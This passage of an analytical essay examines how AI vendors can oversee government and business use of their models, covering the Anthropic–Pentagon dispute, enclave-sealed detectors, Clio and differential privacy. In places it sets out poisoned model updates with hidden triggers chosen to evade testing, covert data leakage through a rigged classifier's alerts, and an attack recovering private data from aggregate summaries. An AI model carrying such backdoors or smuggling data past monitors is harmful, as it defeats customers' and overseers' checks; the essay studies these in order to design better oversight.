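Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that part of the justification for the designation came from a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Media reports linked this use to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been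 a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

A vendor without an oversight channel has to check whether a customer is following its usage policy by asking people who know how the customer uses the model. In this episode, the department treated such a question as a sign of a threat.

### Shutdown, poisoned updates and withdrawal

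Michael warned in a memo of 2 March, and again in a declaration of 17 March, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he left out this warning and discussed only the risk from updates. By the time Lin considered the full case, the government was saying that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It now feared that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" replacement, a new model with hidden harmful behaviour.

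A poisoned update is technically more plausible than a remote shutdown, because isolation does not prevent it and testing may not reveal it. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million and the department tests it on 100,000 random prompts, the chance of triggering the fault is about 10 percent. A saboteur could make the fault even harder to find by choosing a trigger testers are unlikely to try, such as the name of a future operation.

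However, any AI vendor could do this. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin could not see why open disagreement about a contract suggested secret sabotage. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal, and that the government was discussing using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

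Anthropic could also stop supplying new models. The department would keep a working copy of the old one, so an operation in progress would not fail, but the copy would become outdated. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas of the Washington appeals court raised this concern at the hearing on 19 May, saying it hardly mattered whether the judges considered the current model or the one the department would need three months later, since the two would be so different.

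### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, as the majority read the law |
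| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | The court set the designation aside | The designation remains in force |

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond. She read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, not at openly insisting on a contract term.

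Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, found that the 2018 law depends on what Anthropic does and does not require a bad motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. The lack of a kill switch did not help Anthropic, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department could not use systems that were never updated.

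Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach". In her opinion, the law covered deliberate subversion by deception, not a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) was the only outside group to file a brief in Washington supporting the government. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company may decline the government's business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a fair objection to a vendor that can block requests. It applies less well to Claude Gov, because Anthropic could complain about a use or end the contract but could not stop the model.

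On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, a vendor can still be accused of being able to interfere with its model even if the model runs on an isolated network.

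### OpenAI's cloud agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, hours after the government broke with Anthropic, and published the main terms the next day. It named three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. But the contract allows the department to use the models for all lawful purposes. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so a change in those rules might change the limit.

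OpenAI relies on technical control to enforce its red lines. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI runs the safety software and can update its classifiers, and engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved. The company says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
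| Where the model runs | Secured government systems, through partners' platforms | Cloud only |
| Monitoring | Risk scores the vendor cannot see | Classifiers the vendor runs and updates |
| Vendor's cleared staff | Access only when the department grants it | Involved in the deployment |
| Permitted uses | Policy bans two uses outright | All lawful purposes, within stated limits |

In early March, after public criticism, OpenAI announced additional contract wording that bars the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services unless the contract was changed again. The clause on purchased data closes a gap, because such data can reveal a person's movements without a wiretap. But the word "intentional"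 leaves room for surveillance that targets someone else but also collects Americans' data.

In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the department's business, so his judgement needs independent support.

Some of that support comes from the red lines themselves, because whether a use crosses one can depend on facts outside the model's input. Suppose an analyst asks the model to match a million phone locations with names. The request could be part of a lawful search for foreign agents or of mass surveillance of Americans, depending on where the data came from. A classifier processes the text of the request, which may not include the data's origin. Similarly, a model that identifies vehicles in drone footage cannot determine whether a person will approve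 the strike that follows.

Cleared staff could ask about the context, but they cannot read everything. If the department makes a million requests a month, ten of them cross a red line, and staff read 1,000 at random, they have about a 1 percent chance of seeing any of the ten. They would need to use the classifiers to select what to read, so they would miss violations that the classifiers failed to flag. The government also decides who holds a clearance and what each person may see. An employee who found a violation might be unable to describe it to OpenAI executives who lacked the right clearance.

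OpenAI may be technically able to block uses that it has no contractual right to block. A vendor that runs the safety software can usually set it to refuse requests, and OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks it. But the contract permits all lawful purposes, so OpenAI might breach it by blocking a lawful use that crosses one of its red lines. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing who decides when a classifier blocks a request and a commander objects.

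### Gemini on customers' own premises

Google offers a commercial version of the same arrangement by letting customers run its Gemini models on isolated systems on their own premises. For its ordinary cloud models, Google prohibits harmful uses and can log suspicious prompts to investigate abuse, but this monitoring requires the prompts to reach Google. On an isolated system, a ban on harmful use can still bind the customer, but Google cannot receive automatic reports of a breach.

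A filter installed alongside the model could still block a dangerous request, but if a user tried 300 versions of that request before one succeeded, nobody at Google would know. The customer's security team could find the attempts if it logged requests and reviewed the logs.

The people who maintain the system may be the only oversight channel left, so a ministry buying it should ask whether those people can read prompts and whether they must report suspected misuse to anyone outside. If a local contractor maintains the system under the ministry's supervision, Google may know no more about how Gemini is used than Anthropic knows about how Claude Gov is used.

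Commercial customers also avoid part of the dispute that Anthropic had with the department. A bank normally does not want to use the model for anything the vendor forbids, so it loses little by accepting the restrictions, but a defence ministry may consider a forbidden use one of its lawful duties.

### The channel as a supply-chain risk

Software that can refuse requests lets a vendor enforce its limits, but it can also interrupt a military operation because of an error, a change in company policy or pressure from another government. Suppose a classifier meant to detect autonomous weapons mistakenly blocks an officer who is using the model to sort radar reports during a missile attack. An intruder who took over the vendor's update system could cause the same failure deliberately, and attackers have targeted suppliers in earlier breaches.

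The majority's reading of the 2018 law applies to this kind of channel at least as well as to Anthropic's training. On that reading, a vendor that updates a classifier is skilfully controlling the product, and a classifier that refuses a request denies the product's function. A vendor would therefore present a clearer supply-chain risk if it could enforce its red lines more effectively.

The department nevertheless accepted OpenAI's channel while excluding Anthropic, which had none. The simplest explanation is that the department cared more about the contract than about remote access. The Washington majority's finding supports this: the department excluded Anthropic because the company had refused an essential contract term. OpenAI had agreed to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, so the department had less reason to expect OpenAI to use its control against the department.

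The channel is a weaker safeguard than it first appears, because OpenAI knows that if it blocked a lawful use it considered unacceptable, it would risk the treatment Anthropic received. The channel is more useful against people the department also wants to stop, such as a soldier misusing an account or a spy with a stolen login.

An allied ministry that rented an American model through the cloud would depend on a foreign vendor and on the US government, which could order the vendor to cut off service. An isolated copy would protect the ministry from a sudden shutdown, but the ministry could still lose access to later versions.

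Without a channel, the vendor depends on training, contract and trust. Training still works on an isolated network, but the model can lack context, just as a classifier can. A contract gives the vendor a remedy only if the vendor learns of a breach, and the evidence would probably be classified. The department said it no longer trusted Anthropic, and Anthropic had no way to confirm that the department was respecting its two restrictions.

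### Seeing without acting

The department could in principle tell a vendor how it uses a model without letting the vendor interfere. It could send reports out of a classified network through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. But armed forces usually worry more about secrets getting out than about updates coming in, since they can test an update before using it. Even the number of prompts about a particular port might reveal a planned operation.

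A safer version could build on the monitor that Claude Gov already has. The department's security officers could review the risk scores and send Anthropic a short report every three months. The report might list 40 severe alerts, of which officers had explained 38 and were still investigating two. Anthropic would learn of a possible problem without learning about any operation. It would still have to trust the department to run the monitor on all its traffic, the same weakness that researchers exploited in the Clipper chip.

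Anthropic would then need some way to respond to a bad report, because otherwise the department would have little reason to take the report seriously. But if Anthropic could withhold its next model, it would regain the power to act, only more slowly. As a compromise, the contract could set a notice period, requiring the vendor to keep supplying and supporting its models for six months after a dispute began, so that no commander lost a tool in the middle of an operation. Six months seems practical, because the department's own deadline for removing Claude was about that long and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

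Anthropic proposed other measures in its April brief, such as acceptance tests, controls on particular missions, and limits on only those systems involved in autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The majority held that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a detailed inquiry into every use of Claude. The ruling lets the department reject these compromises, but the department can still agree to them in its next contract.

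### Inspectors with the customer's clearance

Inspectors the department trusts could do much of the checking that it would not let a vendor do. They could read the prompts on the classified network and ask questions outside it, such as where a set of phone records came from or whether a person approved a strike. This would give them context that classifiers lack. They could send the vendor only a conclusion, with no operational details.

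The department already has an inspector general, who investigates internal misconduct and reports to both Congress and the secretary. But the inspector general checks whether officials follow the law and the department's rules. Anthropic's restrictions went beyond both, so the inspector general would have no obvious reason to enforce them unless the contract made them binding. The president can also dismiss an inspector general, which matters if the president or senior officials are responsible for the misuse.

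An outside body would be more independent. The vendor and the department could jointly appoint a nonprofit evaluator such as METR for a fixed term, and agree that neither could dismiss it alone. The government could still withdraw the clearances of the evaluator's staff, so the contract would need to treat an unexplained withdrawal as a failed inspection.

Such inspectors could see how the model is used in the vendor's place, but they could stop a use only if the contract let them. They would also need to report to someone outside the department, such as a congressional committee with the right clearances, because an official inside the department who received their findings might be the one who ordered the use.

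## Monitoring inside sealed, attested computers

Inspectors with the right clearance are still people reading confidential text, so engineers have been trying to build systems in which only software reads it. The detector runs in an enclave, a part of the computer that the hardware seals off even from the machine's operator. Customers check which program is running there before handing over the key to their data.

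*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, describes the basic components of such systems. The processor prevents all other software, including the operating system, from accessing the enclave's memory, and disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to watch a program run. It can also sign a statement identifying the program in the enclave, a process called remote attestation.

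### From key request to alert

Suppose a bank keeps 30 days of encrypted requests in its own storage, and a thief with an analyst's login is preparing an attack in small steps. The vendor's detector needs to search the record. In a sealed design, one search could go as follows:

1. The vendor publishes the detector program and its hash, which changes if anyone alters the program. Outside experts examine the program, and the bank adds the hash, say 7C1E, to its list of approved software. (Real hashes are much longer.)
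2. The vendor starts the detector in an enclave. The processor calculates the hash of the program it has loaded, a step that engineers call measurement.
3. The detector creates a new public key and a matching private key that never leaves the enclave.
4. The detector asks the bank's key service for the key to the record. The key service replies with a random number.
5. The processor signs a statement containing the hash, the detector's public key and the random number. Its signing key is unique to the chip, and the chip maker has certified it.
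6. The key service checks the certificate, the signature, the random number and the hash. If everything is right, it encrypts the record's key with the detector's public key and sends it. Otherwise it refuses.
7. The detector decrypts the record inside the enclave, compares the requests and finds the thief's pattern.
8. The detector encrypts a full alert for the bank's security team and gives the vendor only a category and a severity, such as "cyberattack, severe". It then erases the text and the key.

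If a vendor employee adds a line of code that copies the bank's text to a file, the hash changes and the key service refuses the request. The employee cannot claim the old hash, because only the chip can sign the statement, and cannot reuse yesterday's statement, because it would contain the wrong random number. The vendor's network carries the record's key, but only the detector can decrypt the key.

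Attestation lets the bank authorise one particular program, whereas with an ordinary customer-managed key it authorises the vendor's account, and so any program using that account. Attestation also makes a secret government order harder to carry out, because altering the detector to export text would change its hash, and the vendor would have to ask the bank to approve the new version.

The bank still has to know what the approved program does. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that a perfectly attested program might guarantee a user's privacy or guarantee that it keeps all their data. AI Engineer (2026) adds that even an honest program can have flaws an intruder could exploit, in discussing Bee, a service whose phone app checks attestation before releasing its key.

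Sealing the detector protects only the stored record. If the model itself runs on an ordinary server, the vendor's administrators may still be able to read each request while the model answers it. Sealing the model is harder because a frontier model needs many machines and specialised chips. These must authenticate one another and encrypt the connections between them, and each additional part is another place where a mistake can occur.

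### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has published an unusually detailed design for sealing the model. Its Private Cloud Compute service, introduced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the security problems of ordinary cloud services. Researchers generally cannot check a service's promise not to log requests, and a later version might add logging by mistake. Administrators also need powerful access to repair servers, and criminals try to steal their passwords. Apple therefore set five requirements.

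| Requirement | How Apple tries to meet it |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Servers use a request only to answer it, then delete it |
| Enforceable guarantees | Privacy does not depend on outside equipment, such as the machines that distribute traffic |
| No privileged access | Servers have no remote login or debugging tools, and only logs of types specified in advance can leave |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot single out one user's requests |
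| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can examine the software and confirm that the servers run it |

To meet the last requirement, Apple enters the measurements of every release in a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry undetected. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested software matches an entry. Apple also publishes the software, provides tools for studying it and pays for reports of serious flaws. But Apple can take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish it, so a release with accidental or deliberate flaws could process requests for weeks before outsiders examined it.

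Non-targetability limits the damage if an attacker takes over a server, because the attacker cannot choose whose requests to decrypt. A relay run by another company hides a device's network address, and a single-use credential shows that a request is legitimate without identifying the user. Each device also encrypts its request for only some of the servers. If there were 10,000 servers and each request were encrypted for 20 of them, an attacker who controlled one server could decrypt about 0.2 percent of requests.

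Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that even its own staff could not log in to look at a suspicious request. A monitor would have to be part of the attested program, where researchers could find it, and it would conflict with Apple's requirements. A detector that compares requests over 30 days needs a record of them and a way to tell which came from the same user, but Private Cloud Compute deletes requests and conceals who sent them.

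A business service could relax these two requirements and keep the others. The vendor already knows which bank is its customer. The bank could replace each employee's name with a code that only the bank can reverse, so the detector could link the thief's requests without learning whose login the thief had stolen. The bank would still need protection against a version of the detector made just for it. If customers accept only versions listed in a public log, the vendor cannot secretly introduce such a version, but someone still has to examine each entry.

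### Google's version and OpenAI's open problems

Google's counterpart offers similar protection with weaker outside checks. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes servers that administrators cannot enter even in an emergency and that let no data out by default. An outside auditor reviewed the design, and Google publishes hashes of its programs, but outsiders cannot tell from a hash what a program does. Google's own systems check the servers' attestations against internal reference values, then issue the key that users' devices use to recognise an approved server.

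In November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so. The following June, *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, called Google's assurances hard to verify because the code was closed and no programs were available to inspect. If an AI vendor likewise checked its own detector against its own list, a bank would gain protection against outside intruders but would still have to trust the vendor's account of what the detector does.

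Meta also runs a service of this kind, according to the essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, which says users still have to trust abuse-monitoring systems, among other things. OpenAI is exploring enclaves and attestation, though it did not mention them when it previewed its monitoring system in August 2026. In a 2026 talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that such methods can support strong safeguards without routine human access. The talk's abstract calls this "an open area of exploration" and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

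Appeals are difficult because the vendor must judge a conversation it cannot read. Some customers could disclose the text, but a law firm may be unable to. A second, slower detector in the enclave could review the conversation and the firm's explanation, then output only whether the alert stands. This would correct some errors, though the firm might not accept a machine's decision on whether to suspend its account.

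A detector might suddenly flag 5,000 innocent conversations in a day. Engineers would normally read a few to find the cause. In a sealed system, they would have to reproduce the fault with invented conversations or ask customers for examples, and customers might lose service in the meantime.

Each update changes the hash, so if the vendor improves its detector every week, the bank has to approve 52 versions a year. It could automatically accept every version in the public log, but then it might run a faulty version before anyone had examined it. If it reviewed each version first, its accounts would depend during the review on an older detector that might miss the latest attacks. The bank could reduce the work by reviewing only changes to the part of the program that controls what leaves the enclave.

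### How much an alert can reveal

Publishing the whole detector would help attackers evade it. Gloria Z notes that commercial services face a similar problem, because outsiders need to audit the software without learning the company's proprietary techniques.

The vendor could divide the program in two. A small published part, the wrapper, would hold the bank's key and pass the decrypted text to the other part, a secret classifier. The classifier would have no access to the network or storage, and the wrapper would accept nothing from it except one of a fixed set of alerts. Outsiders could then work out the most information that could leave the enclave by examining only the wrapper. Apple's rule that only logs of types specified in advance may leave a server follows the same principle.

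Suppose the vendor's copy of an alert contains one of eight categories and one of four severities. That makes 8 × 4 = 32 possible alerts. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and five bits can distinguish 32 possibilities (2⁵ = 32). An alert therefore carries at most five bits, however long the conversation is.

Five bits per alert are still enough to identify a letter of the alphabet. A classifier rigged to leak data could spell "merger" in six alerts to someone at the vendor who knew the code. At six characters a word, including the space, 100 alerts could carry about 17 words, and 10,000 could carry about 1,700, or several pages of text.

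The wrapper could limit the total information sent to the vendor by sending ten slots a day, each containing one of 32 alerts or a blank. With 33 possibilities, each slot carries slightly more than five bits, so a day's report carries about 50. Over 30 days, the vendor would receive at most about 1,500 bits, or 50 words.

The time of an alert can carry information too. If the classifier can send an alert at any of the 1,440 minutes in a day, the timing can carry up to 10.5 additional bits, about twice as much as the alert itself. The wrapper could prevent this by sending the vendor's report at the same time every day. The bank's own copy could still arrive immediately, so the delay would not help the thief.

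These figures are the worst case, and a detector that did only its stated job would reveal far less. But even a single bit can be valuable if it reveals, for example, whether the bank has discussed buying a particular company. A secret classifier could output "cyberattack, low" to mean yes. Output limits therefore protect well against bulk copying of text but poorly against a narrow hidden search.

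### Clio and monitoring in aggregate

Another way to limit what a vendor learns is to give its analysts only summaries of many conversations. Anthropic built a system called Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights, to do this. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A Claude model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Clio groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
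3. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
4. Claude checks the descriptions, and Clio removes any group whose description contains private information.

Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an AI model found private information in about 10 percent of the original conversations, 1.5 percent of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions. The model had classified 98 percent of examples correctly in a separate test. Like Apple's one-in-a-trillion estimate for photos, the result covers accidental errors, not deliberate attacks.

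In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attack on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations. They assumed that the attacker already knew a few details about the target and could add conversations to the sample. The attacker recovered the target's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases, but succeeded less often when Clio analysed more conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers that it was exploring better filtering and tighter access.

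Anthropic then opened Clio to outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups each studied roughly 250,000 conversations but received only categories and percentages. Anthropic also gave a laboratory at Imperial College London two weeks to identify people from the results. The laboratory identified nobody but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

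Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker would have to guess when a study was running and then get past random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not adequately rule out their attack, and that involving outside researchers and publishing results gives more people the means and motive to try it. The audit is reassuring about the results Anthropic published, but it does not show how well Clio would withstand a well-informed attacker. It also gives business customers little direct evidence, because the pilot used only consumer conversations.

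### Differential privacy and the lone offender

Clio's protection depends on how well a model follows instructions. Differential privacy instead provides a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a published result. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a system modelled on Clio. The system takes at most five keywords from each conversation and adds random noise to each group's size and keyword counts. A language model then writes each group's description from the selected keywords alone.

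To state the guarantee, take two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. For any possible result:

probability with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The same must hold when the two sets are swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and the designers choose ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). A smaller ε gives one conversation less influence, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

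The same guarantee prevents the vendor from catching a lone offender. Suppose a sign in the published summaries would appear 0.1 percent of the time without the offender's conversation. If ε is 1 and δ is close to zero, including that conversation can raise the rate to at most 0.27 percent. The detector in the earlier false-alarm example also had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, but it flagged 95 percent of malicious sessions.

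The privacy guarantee in *Urania* covers one conversation at a time. With ε at 1, ten conversations can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. A persistent attacker might therefore leave a visible trend, but an honest analyst who uses the model all day also gets much less protection. Designers could protect all of a person's conversations together by adding more noise, but this would also hide more attacks.

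Clio has no such formal guarantee, but in its ordinary form it also cannot identify a lone offender, because it discards small groups. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that research uses of the tool never analyse a specific person's or customer's behaviour.

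To catch offenders, Anthropic has to remove some of the protections that make Clio private. For safety investigations, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic used Clio this way to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although none of their conversations broke the rules individually. It excluded certain customers from these investigations, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

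Aggregate summaries are better suited to checking a detector. Anthropic used Clio to find that its classifiers often wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Similar summaries from inside an enclave could help engineers diagnose a faulty detector without reading customers' text. Google already uses a related method for some usage statistics in Private AI Compute. It processes the data in enclaves and releases only anonymous totals.

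### Trust in the chip maker

Attestation shifts much of the customer's trust from the vendor to the chip maker. Anyone who obtained a chip's signing key could sign an attestation for any program, even one that ran on an unprotected computer and copied everything it decrypted. The chip maker's own certification keys would be even more valuable to an attacker.

Hazy Research, a Stanford group, built a private chat system. Its paper, *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), acknowledges that the system relies on NVIDIA, AMD and their firmware, the basic software built into their chips. The group ran its experiments on Microsoft's cloud, so the demonstration also required trust in Microsoft. Gloria Z, who considers whether governments could use enclaves to verify AI agreements, thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders cannot readily audit the hardware.

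Apple has tried to reduce its dependence on any one supplier. In 2026 it began running some of its private AI service in Google's data centres, on Intel and NVIDIA hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the attestation relies on at least two independent companies for components that could leak users' data. A thief with one company's signing key could not forge the whole attestation. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of all the Google hardware in the service. It planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

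In 2025 researchers reported physical attacks that could extract secrets from widely used enclaves. Enclaves therefore protect better against remote intruders and curious administrators than against someone with physical access to the machine. For a hosted model, the people with that access work for the vendor or its cloud company, the parties the customer wants to keep out.

Apple's original design assumed that a skilled attacker with physical access might extract data from a server. Apple inspects and seals its servers to make this difficult, and distributes requests so that the attacker cannot target a particular user. Distributing requests would offer less protection with a detector for business customers, because the detector has to bring each customer's requests together to compare them. An attacker who found the right machine could obtain a bank's whole record, for example.

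### Enclaves on the customer's premises

An enclave protects its contents from the owner of the machine, so its location determines who benefits.

| | Enclave at the vendor | Enclave at the customer's site |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Customer's text from the vendor's staff | Vendor's model and detector from the customer |
| Who checks the attestation | Customer | Vendor |
| Who can handle the machine | Vendor or cloud company | Customer |

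Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting customers' data and protecting the model as separate goals, and a system can pursue either or both. If the model ran on the customer's premises, the vendor could encrypt its weights and release the key only to an attested program that included the detector. If the customer removed the detector, the program's hash would change and the model would not run. The customer would have to break the enclave to run the model without the detector, whereas users of the Clipper chip could defeat its access feature and still use its encryption.

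The customer could still disconnect the cable that carries the alerts. The vendor could make the model stop unless it received a signed receipt for its reports every week, but then the vendor could shut down the model by withholding receipts. A bank might accept that risk, but a defence ministry probably would not. Physical attacks are also a greater danger at the customer's site than at the vendor's, because the customer could study the machine in private for years and a successful attack could expose the model's weights.

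A ministry would have its own doubts about running a sealed foreign program on secret data. It could examine the published wrapper and block all outgoing traffic except a fixed monthly report in plain text. If the report had ten slots, each with a category and a severity or a blank, it would carry about 50 bits. A security officer could read the whole report in under a minute before sending it.

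## Access that leaves a record others can check

Even with a sealed detector, a person sometimes has to read confidential text, for example when a serious alert points to the customer's own managers. Several designs permit such access but make each use visible or costly, so abuse is hard to hide or repeat. Many depend on a transparency log, a public record like the one where Apple lists the software for its private AI servers.

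### How a transparency log works

A log's operator might want to delete or rewrite an embarrassing entry. A hash tree makes such changes detectable. For a log with eight entries, the operator builds the tree in four steps:

1. Calculate the hash of each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives four.
3. Repeat this to get two hashes, then one, called the root.
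4. Sign the root and publish it.

If someone changes an entry in the log, the root changes too. Anyone who kept the old root, which is only 32 bytes long in common systems, can therefore detect tampering without keeping a copy of the log.

The tree also allows short inclusion proofs, which show that a particular entry is in the log. To prove that entry 3 is there, the operator supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The checker hashes entry 3, combines it with these three values in turn and compares the result with the published root. Each hash added to the proof doubles the number of entries the log can hold, so 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, are enough for a million entries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A similar proof shows that the log behind a new root contains all the old entries in the same order.

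The operator could still show different people different versions of the log. To catch this, the people who watch the log have to compare the roots they receive.

Web browsers already rely on such logs. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which any of many certificate authorities can issue. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued a false certificate for Google's sites, and someone used it to spy on people in Iran. Major browsers now reject a new certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to publish it. Google can search the logs for certificates it never requested, and in 2015 it found one that the security company Symantec had issued for google.com without permission. The logs exposed the certificate only after it was issued, and Google caught it because it knew which certificates it had requested and had a reason to look.

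### Public traces of secret court orders

Surveillance orders are harder to publish, because a suspect who saw one would change their behaviour. US courts often seal these orders and forbid companies to tell the people concerned. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016 for data on 57,392 accounts, and that because of this secrecy the public could learn little more than such totals. It also reports that courts forgot to unseal orders whose secrecy had expired, and that one Brooklyn prosecutor forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

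A federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, had proposed a public cover sheet for every sealed order. Frankle and colleagues replace the sheet with entries in a public log:

1. A judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the order from the commitment, and the judge cannot later substitute a different order. The judge also posts the date on which the seal expires.
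2. The police send their request to the company and post a commitment to it. They add a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it shows that the request matches an order to which a judge has committed.
3. The company checks the order and the police's entry, hands over the data, and posts a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
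4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment.

A prosecutor with a forged order could not produce the proof in the second step, because no judge would have posted a matching commitment.

The courts could also publish totals without revealing any one judge's figures. In a simplified example, three judges each split their number of orders into two random-looking shares and send one share to each of two servers.

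| | Orders | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| Judge B | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge C | 2 | −6 | 8 |
| Total | 13 | 6 | 7 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes the sum. The two sums, 6 and 7, give the correct total of 13, but neither server learns how many orders any judge issued. In the full design, twelve appeals courts run the servers, and the individual figures stay secret as long as at least one of the twelve is honest. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the servers added up the orders in less than 20 seconds. Counting the judges who had issued more than a given number of orders took tens of minutes for a few hundred judges, which is acceptable for a report that appears twice a year.

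The main weakness is that cryptography cannot make people record what they do. Frankle and colleagues assume that judges post every order. If the police and a company collude to post nothing, they rely on a trial judge to ask for the missing entries when the data appears as evidence. Spying that never leads to a trial would escape that check. Even a sealed entry can reveal something, since a gang in a quiet district might guess why the local judge had posted one. Judges could avoid this by signing on behalf of a larger group of courts.

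### Decryption that depends on a log entry

Matthew Green, who had criticised Ozzie's vault of phone passcodes, later worked on a stricter approach with Kaptchuk and Van Laer. Their 2021 paper, *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, describes a system that technically prevents investigators from decrypting anything until they have logged a warrant. The researchers wanted to prevent both abuse by the system's operators and the theft of escrowed keys.

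Their results differ sharply for future and past messages. Prospective access covers only messages sent after investigators activate a warrant. A device can use the current log when it encrypts a message, making it readable to investigators only if a warrant already applies. The researchers built this from fairly standard cryptographic tools.

Retrospective access covers messages sent before the warrant was issued. Because the warrant does not exist yet when a message is sent, the device has to encrypt the message so that a future log entry can unlock it. This requires a form of witness encryption, in which anyone who can prove that some condition holds can decrypt the data. Known methods are far too slow for everyday use and depend on mathematical assumptions that cryptographers have tested much less than those behind ordinary encryption. Green and colleagues showed that these problems are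 hard to avoid, because anyone who built a retrospective system would in effect have built witness encryption too.

AI monitoring mostly needs retrospective access, because a reviewer who receives an alert wants to see what the thief with the stolen login asked last week. But a bank that stores the requests under its own key can avoid witness encryption, because its key service is always running and can check the log itself. The key service, or an enclave, would decrypt a conversation for a reviewer only after receiving an inclusion proof for an approved request. The bank would then depend on the key service or the chip maker to enforce the condition, whereas Green and colleagues wanted the condition enforced mathematically.

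### Making access expensive or uncertain

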